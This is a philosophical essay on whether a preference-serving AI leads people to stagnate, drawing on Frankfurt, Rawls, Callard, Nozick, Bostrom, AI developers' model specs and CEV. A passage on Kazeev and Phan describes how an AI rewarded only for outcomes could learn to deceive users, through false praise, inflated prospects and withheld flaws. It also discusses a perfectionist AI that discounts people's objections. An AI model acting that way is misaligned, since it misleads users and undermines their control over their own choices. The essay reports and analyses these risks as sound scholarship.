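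An AI could still end such discontent without meeting the demand. It could give the man friendlier company than his neighbours, or reassure the neighbours that they had nothing to reconsider. In the 1820s, British shoppers who felt guilty about slavery could buy Indian sugar that slaves hadn't grown, usually at a higher price. An assistant would also have eased their guilt, for less money, by telling them their usual sugar was fine.

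## Do people's preferences already include wanting to grow?

A British shopper who felt guilty about slave-grown sugar may have wanted to stop doing wrong as well as to feel better. If so, an assistant that told her the sugar was fine would have calmed her without giving her what she wanted.

Someone who favours an AI that gives people what they want can answer the worry about stagnation by arguing that people also want to learn, to earn what they have and to become better, and that these are preferences like any others. On this view, an AI that satisfies all of a person's preferences must leave her room to grow. If it halts her development, its model of what she wants is wrong and needs to be improved.

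This defence is strong because it relies only on the AI's own standard of giving people what they want, so nobody has to accept that growth is good for people who don't care about it. But it depends on how many people want to grow, what exactly they want, and how an AI weighs that wish against a wish for an easy evening.

### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of such wishes in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He called a desire to do something, such as watch a video, a first-order desire. He thought only humans also form second-order desires, such as wanting to want to practise.

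A person can have a second-order desire without wanting to act on the desire it is about. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt cares more about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Ruth has one if she wants her wish to practise the piano to make her practise. If she only wanted to know how a musician's longing feels, she would be like the doctor.

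Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three addicts, as Pomona College's course notes on the article explain. One hates his addiction but takes the drug anyway, so the desire that moves him isn't the one he wants to be moved by. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants to want the drug. The third is delighted to be an addict, and Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely even though he couldn't have stopped.

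Ruth on her sofa is a mild case of the unwilling addict. An AI that lines up another video serves a real desire of hers, but one she hopes to resist.

Second-order desires may not always show what a person really wants. The Pomona notes ask whether someone might be freer if she acted on the desire she wishes she didn't have. A man who grew up believing that love between men is wrong may want to be rid of his attraction to other men, and an AI that helped him would be helping to impose his upbringing on him. Ruth's wish to want the piano might likewise come from her mother's ambition. The notes also ask why we should stop at the second order, since a person can have a view about her second-order desires too. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles ask how a person regards these higher-order attitudes, so Frankfurt didn't think that a desire's being second-order was enough to show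 what the person really wants.

### Do people like difficulty?

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives a reason to expect that nearly everyone wants to grow. His Aristotelian Principle holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities develop or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

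Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before and adds more. People tend to move up whichever chains they are on. How far they get depends on what he calls a race between the increasing enjoyment of being good at something and the increasing strain of getting better. Talent is limited, but training can keep getting harder, so at some point the strain of another step matches the enjoyment it would add, and the person stops there. If Ruth's enjoyment rises slowly, she will stop early and never acquire the desires that harder music would have given her.

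An AI could move the point at which Ruth stops in either direction. If it tutored her well, practice would be less of a strain and she would get further. But Rawls adds that people also stop improving at a skill when it takes time and energy from something they prefer, which is why hardly anyone makes an art of tying shoelaces. If the AI keeps improving the other things she could do with her evening, she will stop sooner.

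Rawls thinks people are moved by enjoyment of this kind "at least when the urgent and pressing wants are satisfied". If he is right, an AI that took care of food and rent would free people to grow, which is close to the opposite of the comfortable stagnation people fear. Rawls suggests, for example, that a prisoner with spare time might invent elaborate ways of doing his daily routines. But unlike Ruth, who has an unlimited supply of videos, the prisoner has little else to do.

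Rawls points to the play of children and animals and to the way religions and pastimes keep growing more intricate, and he supposes that natural selection favoured creatures who liked a challenge, but he offers no measurements. People's spending is better evidence. They pay to run marathons and to take lessons in instruments they will never play professionally. Some of them want health or admiration, but people who only wanted to hear the music could have bought a recording instead of taking lessons.

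People also use commitment devices, which make a tempting choice harder or more expensive for their future selves. The phone users who paid to keep limits on their apps are one example. Giné, Karlan and Zinman, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% of those offered an account opened one. Smokers offered an account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference was still there at a surprise test after a year.

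These smokers behaved much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and some of them quit. But 89% of the smokers offered the bet turned it down. Many may have wanted to quit but been unwilling to bet on it, and others may have been happy to smoke.

### What if ease wins every evening?

People can sincerely want to grow and still choose something easier every time. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) found that American gym members with monthly contracts of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. They presumably expected to go more often. Rawls allows for this, since he describes a tendency that other inclinations can override. He mentions the risks of training and people's apprehension about them, which may keep someone from starting.

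Suppose that every evening Ruth wants an easy time with a strength of 7 and wants to practise with a strength of 5. She also has a standing wish to become a musician, with a strength of 3. The numbers are invented, and so is the idea that we could put all three wants on one scale. Over a year, an AI could add them up in several ways:

| How the AI treats the standing wish | Total for ease | Total for practice | What Ruth does |
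|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2,555 | 1,825 | Watches videos every evening |
| Counts it once a year | 2,555 | 1,828 | Watches videos every evening |
| Counts it every evening | 2,555 | 2,920 | Practises every evening |
| Lets it decide between the other two | – | – | Practises every evening |

Ruth is the same person in every row, but her wish to be a musician needs a strength above 730 to win if the AI counts it once, and only above 2 if the AI counts it nightly. The AI can't learn from Ruth's mind how often to count a wish that she has all year but seldom thinks about.

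The last row rests on the idea that a second-order volition is about which of the other desires should win. Treating it as one more desire of strength 3 therefore seems to be a mistake, since it is more like a rule for counting votes than a vote. The best reply to the charge that the wish to grow is weak is that a wish can have authority without being strong. In a review of *Aspiration*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hartman reports Callard's complaint that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger. This is true of Ruth, who can side with the piano completely and still want the sofa with strength 7. But an AI that gave her endorsement authority could favor the piano anyway.

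Giving a standing wish full authority can also lead to bad results. Suppose Ruth is ill one evening and wants to rest with a strength of 20. An AI that counted the standing wish each night would compare 20 with 8 and let her rest, while one that gave the wish full authority would send her to the keyboard. Ruth would surely have made an exception for illness if asked, so the AI needs to know the details of what she wants, not just that she wants to be a musician.

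Here somebody has to choose the rule before an AI can read the answer off people's preferences, contrary to what the defence assumed. Ruth's behaviour contains no separate record of her standing wish, so a company that trains its system only on what people do each evening has chosen the first row, perhaps without anyone having discussed it. A company that gives second-order desires authority has also made a choice, and that choice will sometimes favour a desire that comes from a person's shame or from her mother.

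The company could let Ruth choose. She would probably choose differently on a free Sunday than on a Tuesday when she is tired, so this doesn't solve the problem unless the AI gives more weight to choices she makes at some times than at others. A commitment device does that modestly. If Ruth can change the setting whenever she likes but the change takes effect a day later, she keeps control of her evenings but can't give up on the piano just because she is tired.

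The conflict might also fade. If Rawls is right, Ruth will enjoy practice more as she improves. If her wish to practise grows by half a point a month while she keeps at it, it will match her wish for ease in the fifth month, and the running total for practice will overtake the total for ease in the tenth. An AI that expected this and looked a year ahead would recommend practice just by adding up momentary wants. But if Ruth has little talent or a dull teacher, her enjoyment may level off at 6, and the total for practice would then never catch up with the total for ease.

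### A feeling of progress

An AI could also satisfy the wish to grow with an imitation of growth. It could give Ruth a keyboard that secretly corrects her wrong notes, a score that rises every week and an audience that never notices her weak left hand. This would give her what she wanted if she only wanted to feel that she was improving, but she still wouldn't be able to play.

Whether this counts as success depends on what she wished for. *Aspiration* describes two students in a music appreciation class. One wants a good grade and would be glad to get it without learning anything about music. The other also wants the grade, but would reject any way of getting it that didn't bring her closer to appreciating music. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, gives the similar case of a skilled athlete who wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. He wouldn't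 be satisfied with beating children, or with winning because a stronger opponent secretly let him.

So the defence has a good reply for people like the athlete. Their wish is about what really happens, and a fake leaves it unmet even if they never find out. *Free to Optimize* takes the same line about the wish to steer one's own life. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can supply any experience on demand, puts the same question about a whole life.)

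The AI has to find out which kind of wish a person has. Satisfaction ratings won't help, because Ruth would rate the flattering keyboard highly. The students in the Turkish trial couldn't tell how much they had learned, either. A better test is to ask her in advance whether she would want such a keyboard if she knew how it worked. Many people would say no, but some would say yes, just as people already play video games that make them feel like guitarists while knowing that they aren't.

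### People who don't want to grow

Some people may have no wish to grow. Frankfurt (2005) says that when we notice what we are like, we may want to stay that way or to be different. Both are second-order desires, and his theory doesn't favour the wish to change. An AI that gave second-order desires complete authority would therefore protect a contented person's wish to stay as she is. Frankfurt also thought that some adults are wantons, who have no view either way, and Nietzsche's last men could be either wantons or contented people.

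Rawls imagines a man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls says we would naturally look for another explanation first, such as a neurosis that makes him avoid people. But if this is really the man's nature and nobody can change it, Rawls concludes that counting grass is what is good for him.

The defender can reply that such people are rarer than they seem. The Aristotelian Principle leaves open which activities people will want to get better at. Someone with no interest in music or books may be getting steadily better at growing tomatoes. Rawls also says that the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant to self-respect. A person needs an activity that stretches her own abilities and at least one group of people who value what she does, and a village darts team can provide both.

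This defence doesn't help with people who really have no wish to grow. The AI has understood the grass counter's preferences, and by those preferences he has lost nothing. It also isn't obvious that he would be better off wanting to improve himself. Frankfurt says in the same lectures that being divided against ourselves impairs our capacity for untroubled spontaneity and exposes us to psychological disorders. Ruth is divided in this way, since she spends her evenings wishing she were doing something else, and she might envy the grass counter.

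But the number of such people may fall. Rawls describes a "companion effect", in which watching others use well-trained abilities makes us want to do the same. Ruth may have wanted to play because she heard somebody play well. If most people spend their evenings alone with an AI that knows their tastes, they will see less of what their neighbours can do, and fewer of them will want to develop abilities of their own. The AI could then satisfy each person's preferences perfectly while fewer people in each generation wanted to grow.

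### Wanting what you can't yet value

The hardest cases for the defence are those where a person would have to change before she could want something. Ruth's neighbour Daniel, for example, doesn't want to love opera and doesn't know what he is missing.

L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach you something you couldn't have learned otherwise, and they may replace your core preferences with very different ones. To explain the first, she borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul thinks someone deciding whether to have a first child is in the same position.

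This is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, which many AI systems also use. Under this theory, you list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that the person can't fill in the value. She concludes that you can't rationally choose whether to have a child based on what you think having one would be like for you, though you might still choose rationally on some other basis.

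Many philosophers think she exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy argue that people can learn a good deal about parenthood from babysitting or helping to raise a younger sibling. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting, but the same kind of task. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience" (2025)* also holds that people can make the decision rationally.

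An AI might get around the problem by knowing how the same experience turned out for millions of other people, but Sarah Moss's work suggests that it's hard to apply those results to a particular person. In an example from the encyclopedia, half of all the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know which group she belongs to doesn't know her own chances. An AI with enough data could sort people into much finer groups and might predict quite well that Daniel would come to love opera. But that prediction wouldn't give him a present wish to become someone who loves opera, and an AI that acts only on present preferences needs him to have that wish.

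Callard argues that people acquire new values through what she calls aspiration, gradually working towards them before they fully understand them. In Hartman's version of Callard's example, a student called Gina has glimpsed something in classical music and is unhappy that she doesn't care about it more. She signs up for a music appreciation class, though she couldn't say what she hopes to gain from it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. Callard says that Gina acts on a "proleptic" reason, part of which appeals to her now, such as the chocolate or the grade, and part of which only the person she is becoming will see clearly.

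Becoming a parent is often like this too. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that on Callard's account, the decision to have a child comes in the middle of a longer change, in which people spend time with children, imagine having their own and try to find out more.

Another psychology course would serve Gina's current desires much better. Hartman makes this point about decision theory, but it is also awkward for a wish-granting AI, because an AI that maximises the satisfaction of present preferences would enrol her in psychology and she would enjoy it.

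Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a new type of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He ran for those reasons, and over time he came to love running itself. He thinks ordinary desires explain each step. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* also criticizes Callard's account, for giving aspirants only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no actual desire to do it.

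If Katsafanas is right, his view helps the defence. Gina already has several desires that point towards music, including her discontent and perhaps a wish to be more like people she admires. An AI that looked only at how much she enjoys a symphony would miss them, but one that asked her about herself could find them and suggest the class.

Daniel doesn't even have a glimpse, though. Callard accepts that aspiration begins with something in a person's surroundings, before the person has any control over it. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she calls aspirants "characteristically needy people", because they see that their own ideas of what is valuable fall short and they depend on teachers and other helpers. An AI that chooses what Daniel hears each evening is a large part of his surroundings, so it partly determines which aspirations he will ever have.

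The defender's best reply is that Daniel may have a more general wish to keep finding new things to love, without knowing what they are. An AI could then play him an aria now and then because he had asked it to surprise him. This wish seems common, and it would be easy to grant. But the AI would still have to choose among opera, boxing and a religious sect, any of which might win him over, and his general wish gives it no basis for choosing.

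### A society's need for people who disagree

Suppose an AI gives everyone's wish to grow its proper weight, and Ruth becomes a fine pianist and Gina comes to love Brahms. Their society might still stop developing morally, because people usually want to become better by standards they already accept or see others accept. Katsafanas notes that everyone in Callard's examples has models to follow. Callard never discusses someone who aspires to a value that nobody else holds, which was roughly the position of the earliest opponents of slavery.

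The need for self-respect may even discourage dissent. Rawls thinks people can hardly keep believing in what they do unless their associates appreciate it. This need encourages Ruth to practise for her friends, but it doesn't encourage her to tell them that something they all enjoy is wrong.

A society can need dissenters even if nobody wants to be one or live near one. Even people who value open argument may prefer that someone else do the arguing. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each would gain 1 point from having a critic who exposes the town's mistakes. The critic would lose 50 points by losing friends. The town would gain 1,000 points in total, far more than the critic would lose, but an AI that served each resident separately would advise them all to keep quiet.

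An AI that added up everyone's preferences could find the 1,000 points and compensate the critic. But the residents would have to want their mistakes exposed. People seldom want that for the mistakes they are most comfortable with, just as the buyers of slave-grown sugar in 1780 didn't ask for abolitionists.

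## Should a powerful AI promote excellence or serve what people want?

An AI could help Ruth practise, or protect a town's critics, without any theory of what makes a life good. People who don't want to grow are a harder case. An AI could understand them perfectly and leave them as they are, and we wouldn't know whether they had lost anything, however much we learned about their wants.

Ruth's other neighbour, Martin, comes home from an undemanding job, watches videos until bedtime and enjoys them. He has thought about living this way and approves of it. He isn't hooked on the videos, since he stops when he has had enough. He also hasn't lowered his hopes to fit his options, because he could have had lessons in anything. After 20 years with an AI that finds him good videos, he knows about as much as he did at the start. We can imagine a whole society of people like Martin in which nothing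 has changed for centuries.

### Why many economists and liberals start from preferences

On the preference-satisfaction account, Martin's life is going very well because he has what he prefers. The economist John Harsanyi defended the principle behind this account, which he called "preference autonomy", in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person, except for wants that rest on factual mistakes.

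Economists like this account partly because it is practical. Choices are easier to observe than happiness or virtue, and economists can call a change an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody objects, without agreeing on what a good life is.

Liberals also have a moral reason. Some people live for God and others for football, and a government that promotes one ideal seems to treat followers of the others as less than equal. Ronald Dworkin argued along these lines in his essay "Liberalism" (1978). Mill gave a different reason, that a person usually knows his own circumstances better than any official does. Mill's argument would be much weaker if an AI knew Martin better than he knew himself, but Dworkin's wouldn't, because it doesn't depend on who knows more.

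One can also rely on preferences without thinking that fulfilling them is what makes a life good. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson (*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, 2009) treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, since well-informed people tend to choose what benefits them. On their view, Martin's contentment is a reason to think his evenings are good for him, but other evidence could outweigh it.

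The simplest version of the account, which adds up fulfilled desires, has a serious flaw. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose gives him no pleasure, but he has a lifetime's supply, so he gets what he wants every day. The simple version implies that he is doing very well, and that an AI that maximised the total would have a reason to hand out the drug.

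Parfit considers a version that counts only global preferences, which are about how one's life goes as a whole. Hardly anyone comparing the two lives would choose the one with the addiction, so this version gives an AI no reason to create wants. But by this version, nothing is wrong with Martin's life, because he also has a global preference for the life he leads.

### What a perfectionist thinks Martin lacks

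Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that humans have a characteristic activity, just as flute players do, and that a good human life consists in doing this activity, living by reason, excellently. He stressed that a person has to be active, noting that the crowns at the Olympic Games go to those who compete, not to the strongest people present. So an AI that handed Martin finished results wouldn't improve his life by this standard.

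Nietzsche cared mostly about the highest human achievement, and in "Schopenhauer as Educator" (1874) he wrote that humanity should work to produce great individuals. An AI built on Aristotle's ideal would try to develop Martin's abilities, while one built on Nietzsche's might leave him on the sofa and focus on the most gifted pianist in the city.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka turned these ideas into a systematic theory in *Perfectionism* (1993). He holds that the best life develops the properties essential to human nature, which he takes to be our bodies and our abilities to form beliefs on evidence and to make and carry out plans. He values knowledge more when it is general and explains other things, and plans more when they reach further into the future and organise many smaller aims. Martin may know the plots of a thousand videos, but these facts explain little else. In the pure version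 of Hurka's theory, pleasure has no value in itself, so Martin's enjoyment doesn't make up for this.

In "Essence and Perfection" (1999), Philip Kitcher asked why we should develop a property just because it is essential to humans. He also doubted that biology picks out a human essence that could support Hurka's perfectionism. A perfectionist can instead list knowledge, achievement and friendship as good without appealing to human nature, but must then defend that list against people who would choose a different one.

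### Having the option without using it

The capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, is a middle position. It measures a person's situation by what she is really able to do and be. Sen compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including health, imagination and thought, play, and planning one's own life. She thinks governments should secure these for adults up to some threshold and let each adult decide whether to use them. Children, however, may have to go to school even if they don't want to.

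By this standard, Martin has lost nothing so long as he could still live differently. But abilities fade when people don't use them. After 20 years of videos, he may find it hard to follow a book for an hour, or have nobody to play music with. An AI that protected his capabilities might therefore have to interest him in something else now and then, although he never asked it to.

In the society of Martins, the AI could still teach anyone to play the piano, so in one sense everyone keeps the option to learn. But it isn't clear that the option is real if nobody has taken it for 300 years and nobody knows why anyone would.

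### Would you plug in?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences in advance and forget that they aren't real while you're inside. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had, and because we want to be a certain kind of person.

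Nozick aimed this case at the view that only experiences matter, though people often cite it in favour of perfectionism. A preference theorist can agree with him, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants if she only has the experience of writing one in the tank. The case is even less of a problem for Martin, who knows he is watching videos and likes doing so.

Later experiments suggest refusals also have another cause. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, told students to imagine they had been in the machine all along by mistake, and asked whether they would like to leave. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, compared the original case with one about a stranger who had already spent half his life inside. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience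 Machine*, replaced the machine with pills.

| Study | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in yourself | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in yourself | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives you good experiences | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves your abilities | 89% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; your real life is unknown | 46% |
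| De Brigard | Stay in; you are really a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; you are really in a high-security prison | 87% |
| Weijers | Decide what is best for the stranger | 55% |

The groups were fairly small, and some people may have refused Nozick's machine because they didn't trust it to work. But if people cared above all about contact with reality, far more than half of De Brigard's students should have chosen the real life in Monaco. Many people seem to favour the life they already have.

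This preference for the familiar makes it harder to judge a contented society, whether from inside or outside. The Martins would vote to keep their way of life partly because it is the one they know, and we may dislike their world partly because we are used to ours. When Weijers removed most of this bias by asking about a stranger, opinion split almost evenly, which gives neither view much support.

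In the same passage, Nozick describes a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced. A wish-granting AI is much closer to this machine than to the tank. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". A preference theorist will reply that this is bad only for people who mind it, and that Martin doesn't mind it.

### Is a permanent halt an existential catastrophe?

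Nick Bostrom thinks a lasting halt could be as serious as extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to drive intelligent life from Earth prematurely extinct, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. One of his four classes of existential risk is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, when its control over nature would be close to the maximum possible.

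A comfortable halt under a very capable AI might not fit that class, since the AI could go on improving technology while people stayed as they were. It would then be a "flawed realisation", Bostrom's class for a humanity that reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable way. Toby Ord's term "desired dystopia", from *The Precipice* (2020), fits the Martins better. It means a permanent bad future that most people want, and one of his examples is a world that never recognises some serious injustice.

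A preference theorist would first ask who finds the lost development desirable. If nobody alive wants it and nobody later will, its loss frustrates no preference. She could add that many people would still live good lives, and that all of them could have what they want. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, on an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years, would come to 10^16 lives of normal length.

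Some preference theorists also count the satisfaction of people who might otherwise never exist. They would regret stagnation that kept humanity on one planet, because other planets could hold many more satisfied people. But their objection concerns only the number of satisfied people, so an AI could meet it by filling the galaxy with people like Martin.

Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and change course. Even a convinced preference theorist, unless completely certain, therefore has a reason to avoid a halt that nobody could reverse. An updating AI would in principle allow a change of course, because it would follow the Martins if they changed their minds, but they might have lost the habit of asking whether they should.

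### Four AIs for Martin

An assistant built on each of these accounts would treat him differently:

| What the AI aims at | Has Martin lost anything? | What it does for him |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling his preferences | No | Finds him better videos, and a piano teacher if he ever asks |
| Protecting his capabilities | Only if he could no longer live otherwise | Leaves the videos alone but keeps other options open and known to him |
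| Developing his capacities (Aristotle, Hurka) | Yes | Tries to interest him in something demanding |
| Producing great individuals (Nietzsche) | It hardly matters | Leaves him with the videos and helps the most gifted |

A perfectionist AI wouldn't have to switch off Martin's screen to develop him. Hurka counts choosing one's own life as a human excellence, so he thinks perfectionists have good reason to avoid force. A man who practises scales only to get his videos back isn't exercising much judgement. An AI that followed Hurka might just mention a woodworking class every few months, which is roughly what the capabilities AI would do too. The two would differ if Martin said no every time. The capabilities AI could stop once he knew about the class, but the perfectionist AI would still have a reason to look for something that worked.

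### The case against a perfectionist AI

An AI that promoted excellence would need an ideal of it, and people disagree deeply about ideals. Hurka's measure favours long, complicated projects, so it would probably rank a general above a hermit who has given up projects for prayer, whereas the hermit's religious order would rank the hermit higher. A designer could include both ideals, but would then have to decide how to weigh them when they conflicted.

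A perfectionist AI would also always have a reason to manage people for their own good. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) explain how this could lead to lying even if nobody intended it. People's inflated opinions of themselves help keep them going. If developers reward an AI only for good outcomes, it will learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits gets patients to take it, and that overstating a runner's prospects gets her through marathon training. Similarly, an AI that wanted Ruth to keep practising might never mention her left hand.

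Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a limit on what the AI may do, rather than a benefit to weigh against others. The AI could not give false praise, or keep quiet about Ruth's left hand to keep her motivated. It could still steer Martin to some extent through what it emphasised and when it brought things up.

A mistake about the good life is harder to recognize when a single AI makes it for everyone. Suppose 1,000 schools of equal size each choose an ideal of the good life, and each has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful one. About 100 schools would choose badly, and people could see the damage by comparing their pupils with everyone else's. If a single AI chose one ideal for all the schools, with the same chance of error, there would be a 10% chance that every pupil was harmed. The expected number of pupils harmed is the same in both cases, but if the AI chose badly, there would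 be no schools with a different ideal to compare against.

### Serving wants is also a choice of values

A perfectionist can answer that an AI has to act on some view of what matters. Developers who design an AI to serve preferences have already decided whether Ruth's evenings or her free Sunday should count, and how much weight to give a wish she seldom thinks about. They have also decided that a contented person has nothing more to gain, which perfectionists and many religious people deny. A mistake about this would affect as many people as a mistake about excellence.

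Respect for choice is a contested ideal. A writer for Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models aggressively "WEIRD", social scientists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The writer objects that the constitution is built around privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, and so takes the autonomous individual as its basic moral unit.

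This reply shows that no AI can be neutral, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of AI are equally risky. If Martin decides that an AI serving his wants has been bad for him, he can say so and it will change. If a perfectionist AI has the wrong ideal, it may treat his objection as further evidence that he is poorly developed. The difference in risk is smaller if the first AI has shaped his wants to suit itself, or has left him unable to imagine wanting anything else.

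### The same dispute among AI researchers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a group of assumptions common in AI alignment "preferentist". These include the assumptions that an AI serves a person by maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that it serves many people by maximising the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They object that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that the theory of rational choice provides no criterion for which preferences are acceptable.

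They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A librarian who hands over the novel a reader asked for is doing her job well, but a teacher who does a pupil's homework on request is not. Similarly, a video service and a maths tutor could rightly respond differently to the same request for an easy evening. The proposal is less helpful for a general assistant, which may act as both librarian and teacher within an hour. For such systems the paper suggests the ideal of a good assistant, but the people negotiating that ideal would probably disagree about what a good assistant does for Martin.

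Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation either, because people with bad values may agree on them. They want a fixed minimum standard that negotiation can't lower. It requires an AI to be as competent as possible at solving the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Their main evidence is that people say they want truthful AI and then reward it for agreeing with them.

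The "aspirations" in the subtitle are about the kind of AI people would want to deal with, so this floor places no requirements on Martin. What counts as competent help depends on the user's own goal, so if Martin wants a pleasant evening, a competent AI gives him one.

The proposal closest to perfectionism comes from Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety to psychology when it studied what makes people ill but not yet what makes them thrive. They argue that an AI can avoid every known harm and still do little for its users. They want developers to aim at flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

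They also worry about paternalism, and distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". With consented guidance, a user authorises the AI to bring her actions into line with her higher goals, while other users remain free to choose an assistant that just follows instructions. This suits Ruth well, but Martin would choose the assistant that follows instructions, and his evenings would be the same as with an AI that wasn't designed to promote flourishing. So even this proposal doesn't develop people who don't want it, and a thorough perfectionist would object that they are the people who need it most.

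### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

As of June 2026, the constitution Anthropic published that January asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" and not just their immediate interests. It says Claude should avoid flattery, be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account.

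The constitution also describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care. To avoid imposing its own idea of the good, Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It is fairly clear from that wisdom that flattery is harmful, but much less clear whether a good friend would leave Martin alone.

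OpenAI started closer to serving what people want. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, called the assistant a tool for empowering users and aimed to maximise their autonomy where that was safe. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its AI model guidelines around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also added principles on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). To follow those principles, an AI would have to give some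 weight to what its users are able to do, which brings OpenAI closer to the capabilities approach.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how OpenAI's new rules handle a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask him one simple question and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't question him. This is close to the case of Alice and her fast food, and OpenAI's answer is to remind the user of his earlier request but let him decide. OpenAI considers a model paternalistic if it secretly decides what people really want.

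In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the difference between these approaches may have widened. Both companies admit that their models don't yet fully behave as these documents describe.

The two companies' models would probably treat Martin in much the same way. He has never asked for a reminder, and he endorses his evenings on reflection, so neither model would have much reason to interfere. Reflection matters in OpenAI's new text too, because the model should, according to thezvi, check with people when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. But most people have never thought about their evenings as carefully as Martin has, so the AI has to guess what they would think if they did.

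## Would acting on what people would want if they were wiser solve the problem?

An AI could also be built solely to make that guess and act on it. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would work out everyone's extrapolated volition, or what they would want if they were wiser, and act where humanity's answers agree. Its builders would leave it to wiser versions of Martin and everybody else to decide whether he is missing something on his sofa.

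### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

A helper who knows this still has several options. She could tell Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. If she moves the diamond, Fred gets what he wants but learns nothing. To choose, she would have to know how Fred feels about learning from his own mistakes as well as about diamonds.

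The full definition of CEV has eight conditions:

- *Knew more:* the AI models a Fred who knows where the diamond is, and that Fred asks for box B.
- *Thought faster:* if Fred could work out where the diamond is by thinking for another week, the AI uses the answer he would reach. This also covers thinking better.
- *Were more the people we wished we were:* suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, supposedly to protect others. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he just hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The murder is not part of his volition.
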